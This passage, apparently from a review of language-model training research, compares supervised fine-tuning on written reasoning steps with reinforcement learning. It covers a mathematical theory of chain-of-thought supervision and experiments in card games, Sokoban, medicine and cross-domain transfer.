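In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, Takanami and Pehlevan study a case simple enough to solve mathematically. The task is to find the D hidden weights of a linear formula from L examples. Each step in the chain improves the previous estimate of the weights by gradient descent. They train a small attention model on K-step chains for M different tasks, then test it on a new task, where it can take any number of steps.

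What matters is the total amount of step-by-step training relative to the size of the problem:

φ = M(K − 1) / D

If each task has more examples than weights, the model learns the exact procedure once φ exceeds 1. If each task has fewer examples than weights, φ must exceed D/L, the ratio of weights to examples. With 96 weights and 60 examples per task, that takes 154 tasks for two-step chains and 77 for three-step chains.

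Below that threshold, long chains can go wrong in two ways. Write e for the size of the error and c for what each step adds to it:

- The errors add up: e_new = e + c
- Each step also magnifies the earlier errors: e_new = r · e + c, with r greater than 1

With c = 1 and r = 1.1, the error after 50 steps is 50 in the first case and about 1,160 in the second.

When examples are scarce, a model with very little step-by-step training accumulates errors. With somewhat more training, it starts to use its previous estimate, but incorrectly, which magnifies the errors. It becomes stable, and then correct, only with still more training. Takanami and Pehlevan found the same rise and fall in error when they trained less simplified attention models.

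They suggest that this could explain the dip that Ren and colleagues observed. The resemblance is loose, because the theory varies the amount of training data, whereas Ren and colleagues' dip appeared over repeated passes through the same data.

### How much each factor explains

On harder problems of the same kind, the missing steps explain nearly all of the gap between answer-only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the card game with numbers from 14 to 19, reinforcement learning beat answer-only fine-tuning by 67 points for Qwen and 63 for Llama. Supervised fine-tuning on written steps scored 11 to 15 points higher than reinforcement learning. Five-card problems are a partial exception, because reinforcement learning kept a 14-point lead over fine-tuning on written steps for Llama.

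When the moves in Sokoban were renamed, the main cause of the failure was the fixed wording of the prompts. Varying the prompts closed the gap, even though the training targets still came from third-party software and contained no reasoning steps.

Results in medicine fall in between. In Chen, Cai and colleagues' comparison, the best model scored 8.4 points higher on average than the one trained only on the correct option. SFT on long reasoning chains accounts for 4.8 of those points, a little over half, although the training questions changed along with the targets.

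Existing results don't reliably separate the effect of missing steps from the effect of SFT itself on transfer from mathematics to other subjects. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning beat SFT on chains by 19 points in programming, which seems to suggest that SFT itself is the cause. But with the same base model and teacher, Ren and colleagues turned an 8-point loss into an 18-point gain by using different problems and training for longer. Much of the apparent harm from SFT must therefore come from how researchers carry it out.

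Measuring exactly how much of the failure comes from the missing steps and how much from supervised fine-tuning itself would require results for all four cells of the first table, with the same model, questions and number of examples. Suppose accuracy is 20% after training on answers written by others, 60% with steps written by others, 25% with the model's own direct answers and 80% with its own steps. Adding steps then raises accuracy by 40 points when others write the text and by 55 when the model does, so the share of the failure due to missing steps depends on who writes the text. The least studied cell is training on the model's own direct answers. Chu and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it also allows feedback and repeated attempts.
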